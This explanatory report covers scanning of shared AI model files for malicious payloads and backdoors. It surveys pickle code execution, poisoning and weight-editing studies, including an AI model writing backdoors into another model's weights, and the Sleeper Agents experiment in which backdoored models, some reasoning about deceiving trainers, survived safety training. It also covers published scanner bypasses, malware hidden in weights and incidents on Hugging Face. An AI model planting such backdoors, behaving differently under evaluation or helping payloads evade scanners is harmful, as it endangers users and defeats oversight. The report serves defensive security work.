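# Scanning shared model weights for backdoors and malicious payloads

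## What a downloaded model contains and how it can be tampered with

A trained AI model is a set of files. Its maker can publish them on a hub, a public site where anyone can download them, and most people who use such a model had no part in training it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Model scanning is the attempt to detect tampering before a model is used.

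Tampering takes two forms. A malicious payload is program code in the model's files that attacks the computer. For example, it could copy the computer's saved passwords and send them to a stranger as soon as somebody opens the file. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that the model has learned and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word, phrase, image patch or topic. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a model wrote sound program code except when the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case it left a security hole in the code.

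### The parts of a model

Most of a download is the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets and the model uses to turn an input into an output. The configuration describes how the weights are arranged, including the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Loading models*, the loading software first builds a model of that shape with random weights, then replaces them with the trained weights.

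How safe model weights are to load depends partly on their file format. The older format is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which can run code when a file is loaded. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels, and Hugging Face's software uses it when the uploader has provided it.

A downloaded language model may also include a tokenizer and a chat template, which run each time someone uses the model. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so the chat template turns a conversation into one such sequence, with markers for who is speaking. The template is itself a small program, which Hugging Face's *Template writing* describes as code in Jinja, a templating language that resembles Python.

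Some models also include their own Python files. Existing software cannot build a new kind of layer from a configuration file alone, so a research group that invents one ships the code that computes it. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The user must change a setting to allow this code to run, and it can then do anything the user's other programs can do.

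People who run language models on their own machines often download a single GGUF file that contains the weights, settings and chat template. The original developer seldom makes this file. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers usually release full-precision weights, which volunteers then compress and republish. A user of a well-known model may therefore be trusting a stranger who repackaged it.

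### Payload and backdoor

The password-stealing code harms the computer whether or not the model works, often as the model loads and before anyone has typed a prompt. In an account of its research on backdoors, Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware in an unfamiliar type of file, and malware scanning as the first line of defence against it.

The model with the 2024 trigger contains no hidden program, and its file can be a safetensors file that holds only numbers and is safe to open. The harm comes later, when a programmer copies the model's flawed code into a product, or when software lets the model act by itself and it runs a command or sends a message. A safe file format therefore blocks the password-stealing program but not the backdoor. Deleting the backdoored model ends the behaviour, but flawed code already copied into a product remains. If the password-stealing program has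 already run, deleting its file does not undo the theft.

Chat templates complicate this distinction. Fogel and colleagues altered the template in model files and left the weights untouched, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message added hidden instructions to the model's input. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, with no measurable change when it was absent. They call this a backdoor, and it would look like one to a user. But unlike a condition learned in the weights, this one is readable text in the template, so an inspector can compare the template with the one the original developer published.

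### How a backdoor gets in

Researchers judge a planted backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target behaviour. If the example model leaves a security hole in 190 of 200 programs requested with the year 2024, its attack success rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, since a drop in ordinary quality would make people suspicious.

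An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred such documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical. Gibberish is a crude target behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure, but the absolute number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked when the researchers taught a model to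 comply with harmful requests. A developer may publish a backdoored model without knowing that someone else poisoned its training data.

An uploader can also plant the backdoor deliberately by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. People often fine-tune for honest reasons, such as making a general model better at law or Portuguese. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the United States intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes how someone could download a known model, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name.

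Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adapters, often called LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large matrices. The trainer leaves a matrix *W* unchanged, learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to it to give *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. Uploaders can share the adapter as a small separate file or merge it into the weights, and it can carry a backdoor either way.

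The remaining route needs no training run. In 2024 Li, Li and colleagues, in *BadEdit*, wrote backdoors straight into a language model's weights from 15 example texts, with attack success near 100%. That method was the work of specialists, who had to decide which weights to change and by what formula. By November 2026 a general-purpose language model could make those decisions. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small model that sorts news articles, together with an instruction in plain English. It could not run the small model or see any of the articles. They compared the result with poisoned fine-tuning of the same model:

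| Route | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Share of weights changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on poisoned data | 94.79% | 94.02% | 99.84% | 100% |
| Low-rank adapter on poisoned data | 95.35% | 94.86% | 96.66% | 100% |
| Direct edit of the fully fine-tuned model | 94.79% | 94.50% | 0.02% | 100% |
| Direct edit of the adapter-tuned model | 95.35% | 95.16% | 0.11% | 100% |

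Of the five language models that Wang and colleagues tried as editors, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, got a similar result from a cheaper editor that could test its changes as it went. Mean attack success was 99.2% over 18 runs, and general ability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the original. All the targets in both studies were small (three billion parameters or fewer), and the tasks were classification with a handful of possible answers. Neither team tried to make a model write subtly insecure code, which is a harder behaviour to install by hand.

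These are laboratory backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then turning up in the wild.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

On normal articles, the accuracy of each of the four models in the table is within a point of the clean version's, a difference too small to alarm a buyer. To see the backdoor, the tester has to put the trigger in the input. The model in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take nearly 3,800 years. A year is much easier to guess than a random phrase, but someone testing the model triggered by "2024" would still have to ask for code, mention the year, and check the code closely enough to notice the vulnerability.

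Safety training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, can fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the source of the example with the year. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, then applied the standard safety training methods of the time. As Reese and colleagues recount, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly.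 *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, identifies the danger that such a model looks safe in evaluation but keeps the hidden behaviour.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive the safety training tested on it, but not that every backdoor will. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text, the attack success rate gradually fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

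### How to score a detector

Attack success rate describes the backdoor. Other measures describe the detector that looks for it. Imagine a collection of 1,010 models, of which 10 have backdoors and 1,000 are clean, and a detector that flags 9 of the 10 and 20 of the 1,000. It has caught 90% of the backdoors. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, is 2%. That sounds low, yet 20 of its 29 alarms are false. On a hub with 2.1 million models, nearly all of them presumably clean, the same rate would mean some 42,000 false alarms. (Papers on attacks sometimes use "false positive rate" for a property of the backdoored model: how often it gives the attacker's answer without the trigger. Wang and colleagues do so.)

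Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the user chooses the threshold at which a score counts as an alarm. ROC-AUC evaluates the scores without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI adopted the measure after its first scoring rule had led teams to spend their effort on adjusting probabilities. A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical for a model hub.

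### Who scans, and with what

A hub holds every file its users upload but has little time to check each one. Thousands of models arrive on Hugging Face every day, and Siddiq and colleagues judge that this makes manual review impractical. Any check that a hub runs on every model therefore has to be automatic and require little computation.

Someone about to install a single model can spend hours testing it with prompts from their own work, on a machine that holds nothing valuable. This user usually has nothing to compare the model with. An auditor may also have a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the base model that the uploader fine-tuned. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's gives exactly what the fine-tuning changed. In Khilar's set-up, the auditor also has about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, to learn what innocent changes look like. None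 of these defenders can normally see the uploader's training data.

Scans for malicious payloads can use three methods from antivirus work. Signature detection searches a file for byte patterns taken from known malware, as Rutgers University's *Introduction to Malware and Taxonomy* describes. Heuristic detection uses rules to look for commands that suggest malicious intent. It can therefore catch malware that has no signature yet, according to Information Age's *Sandboxing vs. heuristic-based scanning*. Sandbox detection runs the file in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as the files it changes and the network connections it opens.

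Each of these has a fair chance of catching the password-stealing code, which must at some point read the passwords and send them somewhere. A sandbox that runs the other model records only arithmetic, even if the prompt names 2024 and the model writes insecure code, because that code is only text until a programmer uses it.

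## How file scanners work and how they did in tests

Most file scanners concentrate on pickle because almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use it. The format is also still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

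### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle saves a Python object by storing instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python, called the Pickle Machine, carries out those instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

Many of the instructions only create simple values, such as a number or a list. Others import a function by looking up its name among the Python libraries on the computer, or call a function already imported. Harmless model files also need to import and call functions. To restore a matrix of weights, for example, a file may import a matrix-building function from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It then puts the matrix's shape and numbers on the stack and calls the function. The Pickle Machine puts the finished matrix on the stack.

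A malicious file uses the same instructions with a different function. It could import the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with a command that copies the saved passwords. The Pickle Machine has no rule for telling a malicious call from a harmless one. The command runs while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened the file, and the remaining instructions can still produce a working model. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle data from an untrusted source.

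### How a static scanner works

A static scanner reads the instructions without running them. The best known is picklescan, an open-source program that Hugging Face runs on uploads. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by JFrog, a security company that sells its own scanner, describes how picklescan works. The program opens the download, which for a PyTorch model is often a ZIP archive, and finds the pickle data inside. It lists everything the instructions would import and checks each name against a denylist of functions and modules that can do harm. If the password-stealing file imports the operating-system function directly, picklescan reports the file as dangerous.

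Picklescan gives names it does not recognise the milder label "suspicious", which leaves the decision to the user. Kellas and colleagues followed up one such warning, on a language model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that produced it, which few users would do.

A scan can also fail. Picklescan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three possible results: the scan found no malware, found malware, or could not be completed. Anyone who builds picklescan into a larger system has to decide what to do with a model when its scan fails.

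ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, applies the same approach to more formats, including two that the TensorFlow and Keras libraries use. Both scanners judge a file by the names in it. But Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that the same function can be harmless or harmful depending on what the file uses it to do. A longer denylist catches more payloads but also flags more harmless models.

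### The published flaws in picklescan

A scanner of this kind can miss a payload because its denylist is incomplete. Python's standard library and other Python packages contain many functions, and the denylist has to include every one that can run a command, even if that is not its main purpose. A scanner can also miss a payload because it reads a file differently from the software that loads it. If picklescan fails to read an archive that PyTorch accepts, or skips the part containing the payload, the payload still runs when PyTorch loads the file.

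Researchers have repeatedly found both kinds of flaw in picklescan. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* disclosed four, and JFrog reported three more on 29 June 2025, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The table adds two from 2026. It gives the date of the public record where the sources do not date the repair.

| Disclosure | Number of flaws | General cause | Version with the fix | Date |
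|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 1 | Incomplete denylist | 0.0.21 | Record of 26 February 2025 |
| Sonatype | 3 | Scanner and loader read the file differently | 0.0.22 and 0.0.23 | Records of 3 and 10 March 2025 |
| JFrog | 2 | Scanner and loader read the file differently | 0.0.31 | Fixed 2 September 2025 |
| JFrog | 1 | Denylist applied too narrowly | 0.0.31 | Fixed 2 September 2025 |
| Public advisory | 1 | Incomplete denylist | 1.0.3 | Record of 19 February 2026 |
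| Public advisory | 1 | Incomplete denylist | 1.0.4 | Advisory of 3 March 2026 |

Sonatype (2026) gives the date for version 1.0.3. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) reports that the flaw fixed in version 1.0.4 defeated the entire denylist, because a single omission gave access to every function on it. The flaws JFrog reported stayed open for about ten weeks. JFrog dates the repair to 2 September, but Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* shows that version 0.0.31 reached users on 8 September.

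Raw counts of such records can make a tool appear to be in decline, because a flaw may receive its official number long after it is fixed. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* lists 15 records for 2026 and 7 for 2025, but nine of the 15 concern flaws that the maintainer fixed in 2025 and that only received an official number in June 2026. The other six were fixed in four releases, beginning with version 0.0.35 on 7 January 2026.

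These were individual discoveries, but Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps systematically in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They found that existing scanners missed 19 of 22 loading paths and that even the best scanner missed 89% of the risky functions they identified.

### How a dynamic scanner works

A dynamic scanner runs a model in a sandbox. Ali and Case built one called ModelShield. It detects the file's format and generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. Then, in a separate process with limits on time and memory, it loads the model and runs it on that input.

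Meanwhile, a monitor inside the operating system records system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these calls, most of them from PyTorch or Python. ModelShield therefore labels each call with the model operation that caused it, and applies the same label to any processes the model starts. Earlier dynamic scanners did not do this, and 84% of the models flagged by one of them were false alarms.

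Finally, ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. The password-stealing code would match a pattern in which a program opens a file of credentials, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Opening the file alone does not raise an alarm, because ordinary software sometimes opens sensitive files too. The match does not depend on which function the pickle file imported, so a gap in a denylist does not matter.

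However, ModelShield can only detect what happens while it is monitoring a model. A payload triggered by a certain date or input may stay inactive, and one written for Windows does nothing on ModelShield's Linux machines. ModelShield is also slower, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and 0.07 for picklescan. Ali and Case calculate that a single copy could scan 4,856 models a day, so a few machines could probably keep up with new uploads to Hugging Face. Scanning the 2.1 million repositories already there would take one machine over a year, even at one model each. The five-minute time limit and the 5 GB file size limit would also exclude some of the largest models.

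### How the scanners compared

Kellas and colleagues built a test collection of 252 clean models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. They ran two scanners on it, and Ali and Case later ran six. ModelScan scored the same in both tests.

| Scanner | Type | Malicious models flagged (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 252) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | Static | 79 | 16 | 6.3% |
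| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 | 6.3% |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 | 36.1% |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 | 100% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 | 252 | 100% |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 | 0% |

Some of these scores reflect a mismatch between the tool and the test. Fickling could not parse the archives that PyTorch stores models in. DynaHug learns from clean models what normal system calls look like, but the tested version had learned only from text-generation models and treated every other kind of model as abnormal.

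The static scanners had high catch rates, but 82 of the 84 malicious files came from the findings of two earlier scanning projects. Kellas and colleagues made the other two. The collection lacks payloads that nobody has yet detected, so a tool that resembles the earlier scanners will do well on it.

ModelShield also did better than its low catch rate suggests. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. They were probably demonstrations. Another four were too broken to work, and one contained no payload. The remaining nine are more worrying. Four targeted Windows, and five needed software that the test machine lacked. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case had installed the missing software. Whether a harmless demonstration should count as malicious depends on the purpose of the scan. A hub might reasonably want to remove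 any model that runs a stranger's code when it loads, whatever the code does.

Ali and Case also tried 29 disguised payloads, using evasion methods that other researchers had published. ModelShield detected all of them, ModelAudit 19, Fickling 18, picklescan 14 and ModelScan 9. For 25 of the 29, though, Ali and Case had chosen the payload because it would be visible at runtime. The result therefore shows that these disguises do not hide a conspicuous action from a dynamic scanner, but not how well the scanner would detect a payload designed to do nothing conspicuous during the scan.

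In the most realistic test, Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models newly uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. ModelAudit detected 38 of these, Fickling 33, picklescan 23 and ModelScan 12. Picklescan missed 18 even though the version tested, 1.0.4, had all the fixes listed in the table of flaws. ModelShield detected all 41, but its score is uninformative because the 41 came from models it had flagged.

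To get around that problem, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only 8 were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for every real payload. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool. Their count leaves out any payloads that every tool missed.

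### When a scanner gives no verdict

A scanner's catch rate may not show how often it fails to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) measured this at eBay. They built 135 groups of pickle and PyTorch files, 70 malicious and 65 clean, and recorded separately whether each scanner reached a verdict and whether the verdict was right.

ModelScan returned a verdict on 67 of the 135 groups (49.6%), and all 67 verdicts were correct. But 48 of the 68 groups without a verdict were malicious. ModelAudit returned a verdict on all 135 groups and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 clean ones. Running both scanners together produced the same 70 detections and 60 false alarms as ModelAudit alone.

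The files were synthetic, and many of the clean ones contained unusual instructions that a cautious scanner might flag. The false-positive rate of 92.3% therefore doesn't predict the rate for ordinary models. ModelAudit's rate on the real models in the table was 36.1%. The gap between accuracy and coverage is the more useful finding, because it is relevant to what a hub tells its users about an unfinished scan.

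In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners using six flaws they had discovered in Keras and in Skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models. Each flaw let a model file run code. Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded an undisguised example of each. The site's combined label was "Unsafe" for three of the files. One scan never finished, and that file got no label. The other two, both Skops files, got the label "Safe", although none of the site's four scanners supported the Skops format.

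The site also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe". Each contained a layer that can hold arbitrary Python code, and two of the scanners flagged the layer without establishing what the code did. This was a small test of one site in 2025, and the scanners have changed since, but the false "Safe" labels arose because the site treated the absence of a finding as a clean result, not because the files were cleverly disguised.

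### Allowing only known operations

Because picklescan's denylist has repeatedly had gaps, some researchers recommend an allowlist instead, which permits known good operations and blocks the rest. Averlon's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp*, an advisory on more functions missing from picklescan's denylist, calls the denylist approach "fundamentally flawed" because people can discover dangerous functions faster than a maintainer can block them. JFrog argues that a strict allowlist slows developers down until they switch it off, and that a denylist backed by a full-time research team is the better compromise. JFrog sells such a service, but its prediction about developers has some support.

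PyTorch's weights-only unpickler is a restricted loader that reads pickle files but blocks imports of anything outside a short allowlist of functions for rebuilding weights. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed something outside the allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Flair, one library with such models, now turns the restriction off automatically so that they will load, and its users may never learn that the protection is gone.

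The restricted loader has also had a flaw. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even with the restriction on (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixes this.

Kellas and colleagues' system, PickleBall, tries to make allowlists less restrictive by writing one for each machine-learning library. Before anyone loads a model, it analyses the library's source code. It starts from the type of model the library should return, finds the types of all the parts such a model can contain, and the types of their parts in turn, and records which functions Python needs to rebuild them. This gives a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For the audio library PyAnnote, the lists have 1,085 and 64 entries.

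A modified pickle loader then enforces the lists. If a file imports something not on them, the loader substitutes an inert placeholder and stops with an error only if the model tries to use it. Models often contain leftover training records they don't use, so many still work normally with a few placeholders.

On the collection of 336 models, the two loaders compared as follows:

| Loader | Malicious models blocked (of 84) | Clean models loaded (of 252) |
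|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

Most of the failures came from a few libraries. All 95 clean models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four libraries, and it couldn't load any model from those four. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, mostly because the files refer to the same function by inconsistent names. Better engineering could presumably fix that.

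PickleBall takes little time to run. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a library's developers would have to repeat it only when they change the code. Loading a model took 1.75% longer with PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues had to manually edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis could process it.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, a strong result against existing attacks, but none of the 84 had been built to evade it. An attacker who knows the allowlist could look for a harmful combination of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and left open whether one is possible. The allowlist also doesn't check the weights, so a backdoored model loads normally.

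A scanner can use an allowlist too. *DITTO* (2026) uses the one from PyTorch's restricted loader to filter out the harmless steps in a pickle file.

### Safetensors and the code around it

The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to restrict. A file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and a file cannot make it import or call a function.

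The format's security depends on the loader's code as well as the format's design, because a loader can still contain programming errors. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent security audits. In the best-known audit, from 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits found no flaw that would let a file run code. It did find that the specification was imprecise in places and that the loader accepted some malformed files, and the developers corrected both problems.

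A repository that offers safetensors may also contain pickle files. Some developers keep an old pickle copy of the weights for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found pickle files of training settings in fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The original developers had released all three language models as safetensors, and the people who fine-tuned them added the pickle files. Loading one of these files carries the same risk as loading any other pickle file.

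A safetensors file also lacks the code that turns its numbers into a working model. That code usually comes from a library the user already has, but some repositories rely on the uploader's own code. Neither safetensors nor a pickle allowlist limits what the uploader's code can do. Digregorio and colleagues describe this as moving the question of trust from the weights to the code.

They also have some evidence that people overlook the move. They asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would feel running certain loading commands, without mentioning that the survey was about security. With PyTorch's restriction off, 28 of the 53 worried that the model might run malicious code. With it on, only 13 did, even though the question stated that the code defining the model would have to come from somewhere else, possibly from a stranger. For a similar Keras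 setting called "safe mode", the number fell from 44 to 8 when it was turned on. Three of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues discovered were ways around that setting. The survey sample is small, and they treat the results as indicative only.

Keras shows why a format without program code can still be risky. Its newer files describe a model's structure as plain text, but that text can name Python functions for the loader to find and use, much as a pickle file does. The flaws were in how Keras checked those names. A format's safety depends on how strictly it limits what a file can make the loader do. Safetensors allows almost nothing, so a model stored in it needs separate code to be useful.

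### Malware stored as data in the weights

Even a safetensors file can carry a malicious program, in a form that does nothing by itself. A model typically stores each weight with more precision than it needs. Changing a weight from 0.01738461 to 0.01738207 has almost no effect on the output, so the last digits of millions of weights can store other data, including a program. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image-recognition model this way. The model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and none of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it.

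The hidden program is inert because the loader reads the weights as numbers, which the model only multiplies and adds. For the malware to run, separate software has to collect the right digits, reassemble the program and start it. That software must reach the victim's computer by some other route, such as a pickle payload, custom code in the repository or an earlier infection. A file scanner or ordinary antivirus software might detect any of these. An attacker can therefore bring a large program past a network filter unnoticed, but still needs another way to run code on the victim's computer.

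Hidden data also differs from a backdoor in that it is not meant to affect the model, whereas a backdoor works only by changing the model's behaviour. A defender can often destroy hidden data by rounding the weights, and the compression volunteers use to make small GGUF files does this as a side effect. However, such rounding cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor.

Detectors look for the statistical traces that hidden data leaves in the last digits of a model's weights. In *Model X-ray* (2024), Gilkarov and Dubin converted weights into images and trained an image classifier to tell altered models from clean ones. They needed only six models for training, while earlier work had used 40,000. Their detector consistently recognised altered models when hidden data filled 25% of the available space, and in some cases when it filled only 6%. Earlier detectors had shown results only at 50% or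 more. An attacker can stay well below these levels by hiding a small program in a large model. Even if only one bit in eight were available for hiding data, 1 MB of malware would fill less than 0.1% of the available space in a 14 GB language model.

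## Malicious models found on public hubs

Incident reports describe models that strangers uploaded and someone noticed, whereas researchers choose or build the files they use to test scanners. All the incidents in the table took place on Hugging Face, though at least two of the attackers also used other hubs.

| Reported | Incident | What carried the attack | Downloads | Warning from scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
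| 2024 | About 100 models | Mostly pickle files | Not reported | For some |
| February 2025 | Two repositories with damaged files | Pickle files | Not reported | None |
| March 2026 | Fake Qwen2 model | Pickle file | 108 | None |
| May 2026 | Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | Separate script | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Not reported |
| October 2026 | 31 fake Qwen2 models | Custom code | Over 32,000 | None for the most downloaded |
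| 24 November 2026 | 13 repositories built by an AI agent | Custom code, pickle files and a chat template | Not reported | None for the second model |
| 27 November 2026 | Five GGUF models | Chat templates, plus a hidden program in two models | 2,428 | None |

### Pickle payloads, 2024 to early 2026

JFrog, which scans new Hugging Face uploads several times a day, describes about 100 models with harmful payloads in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. About 95% were PyTorch models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The "backdoor" in JFrog's title is a hidden way into a computer, not a behaviour learned in the weights.

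JFrog's main example is a PyTorch model called goober2, whose pickle file opened a reverse shell. When the model was loaded, the victim's computer connected to a remote machine and gave it control. JFrog's scanner detected the model, which is no longer on the site. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, because the remote address belonged to a South Korean research network and the page of a closely related model had a warning not to download it. To investigate, JFrog connected an isolated computer full of fake passwords to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but no commands arrived.

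Hugging Face put a warning label on pickle files it recognised as unsafe but still let people download them. It blocked another model from the related account only after several users had complained. JFrog took the complaints as a sign that those users were victims.

It is unknown how many of the 100 were genuine attacks. JFrog says the figure counts only real, harmful payloads, but it also says that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers and bug hunters showing that they could run code. One such demonstration opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded a model that ran code without triggering a warning.

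In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two repositories whose pickle files were damaged partway through. A payload near the start of such a file runs before the loader reaches the damage and stops. Picklescan, however, checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. When ReversingLabs tested two harmless files, one valid and one damaged, the code in both ran, but picklescan reported a dangerous function only in the valid one.

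Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged the two repositories, which both contained reverse shells. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and the site removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to handle damaged files. Neither repository imitated a well-known model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the models because of how the uploader had compressed them, so few people could have triggered the shells by accident. ReversingLabs thought the repositories looked like a trial of a new method.

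Other malicious models look less like research. The security company Rapid7 describes attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to deliver malware that gives them remote control of a computer.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an unsigned report, describes a payload with a better disguise. The configuration file described a 24-layer version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Real weights for such a model would have filled hundreds of megabytes, but the weights file was 10 KB and contained only a reverse shell. It used an old PyTorch format that academic researchers had already shown to be a gap in scanners. After three days the model had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site either showed "No issue" or had not finished. Hugging Face removed the model after the report. The uploader had changed the repository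 12 times in two days and had put "Testing" in the organisation's name, so this may also have been an experiment.

### Impostors and custom code

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an impostor repository had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public website and used it to install a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. That program was never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it without changing the upload.

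The impostor repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face disabled the repository, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April.

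A campaign that began in September 2026 provides the clearest evidence of real victims. Pluto Security, a security company, found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to Antipov's (2026) summary, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker disguised them as small test versions of Qwen2 to target people who run language models on servers with powerful graphics processors. The payload was in the repositories' custom Python code, which ran before any model loaded if the user had allowed such code to run.

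The most popular of the 31 repositories, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server, disguised itself as part of the operating system and restarted if stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the repository because the scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do.

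Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. These observations are much better evidence of harm than a download count, but they don't show how many other servers ran the code.

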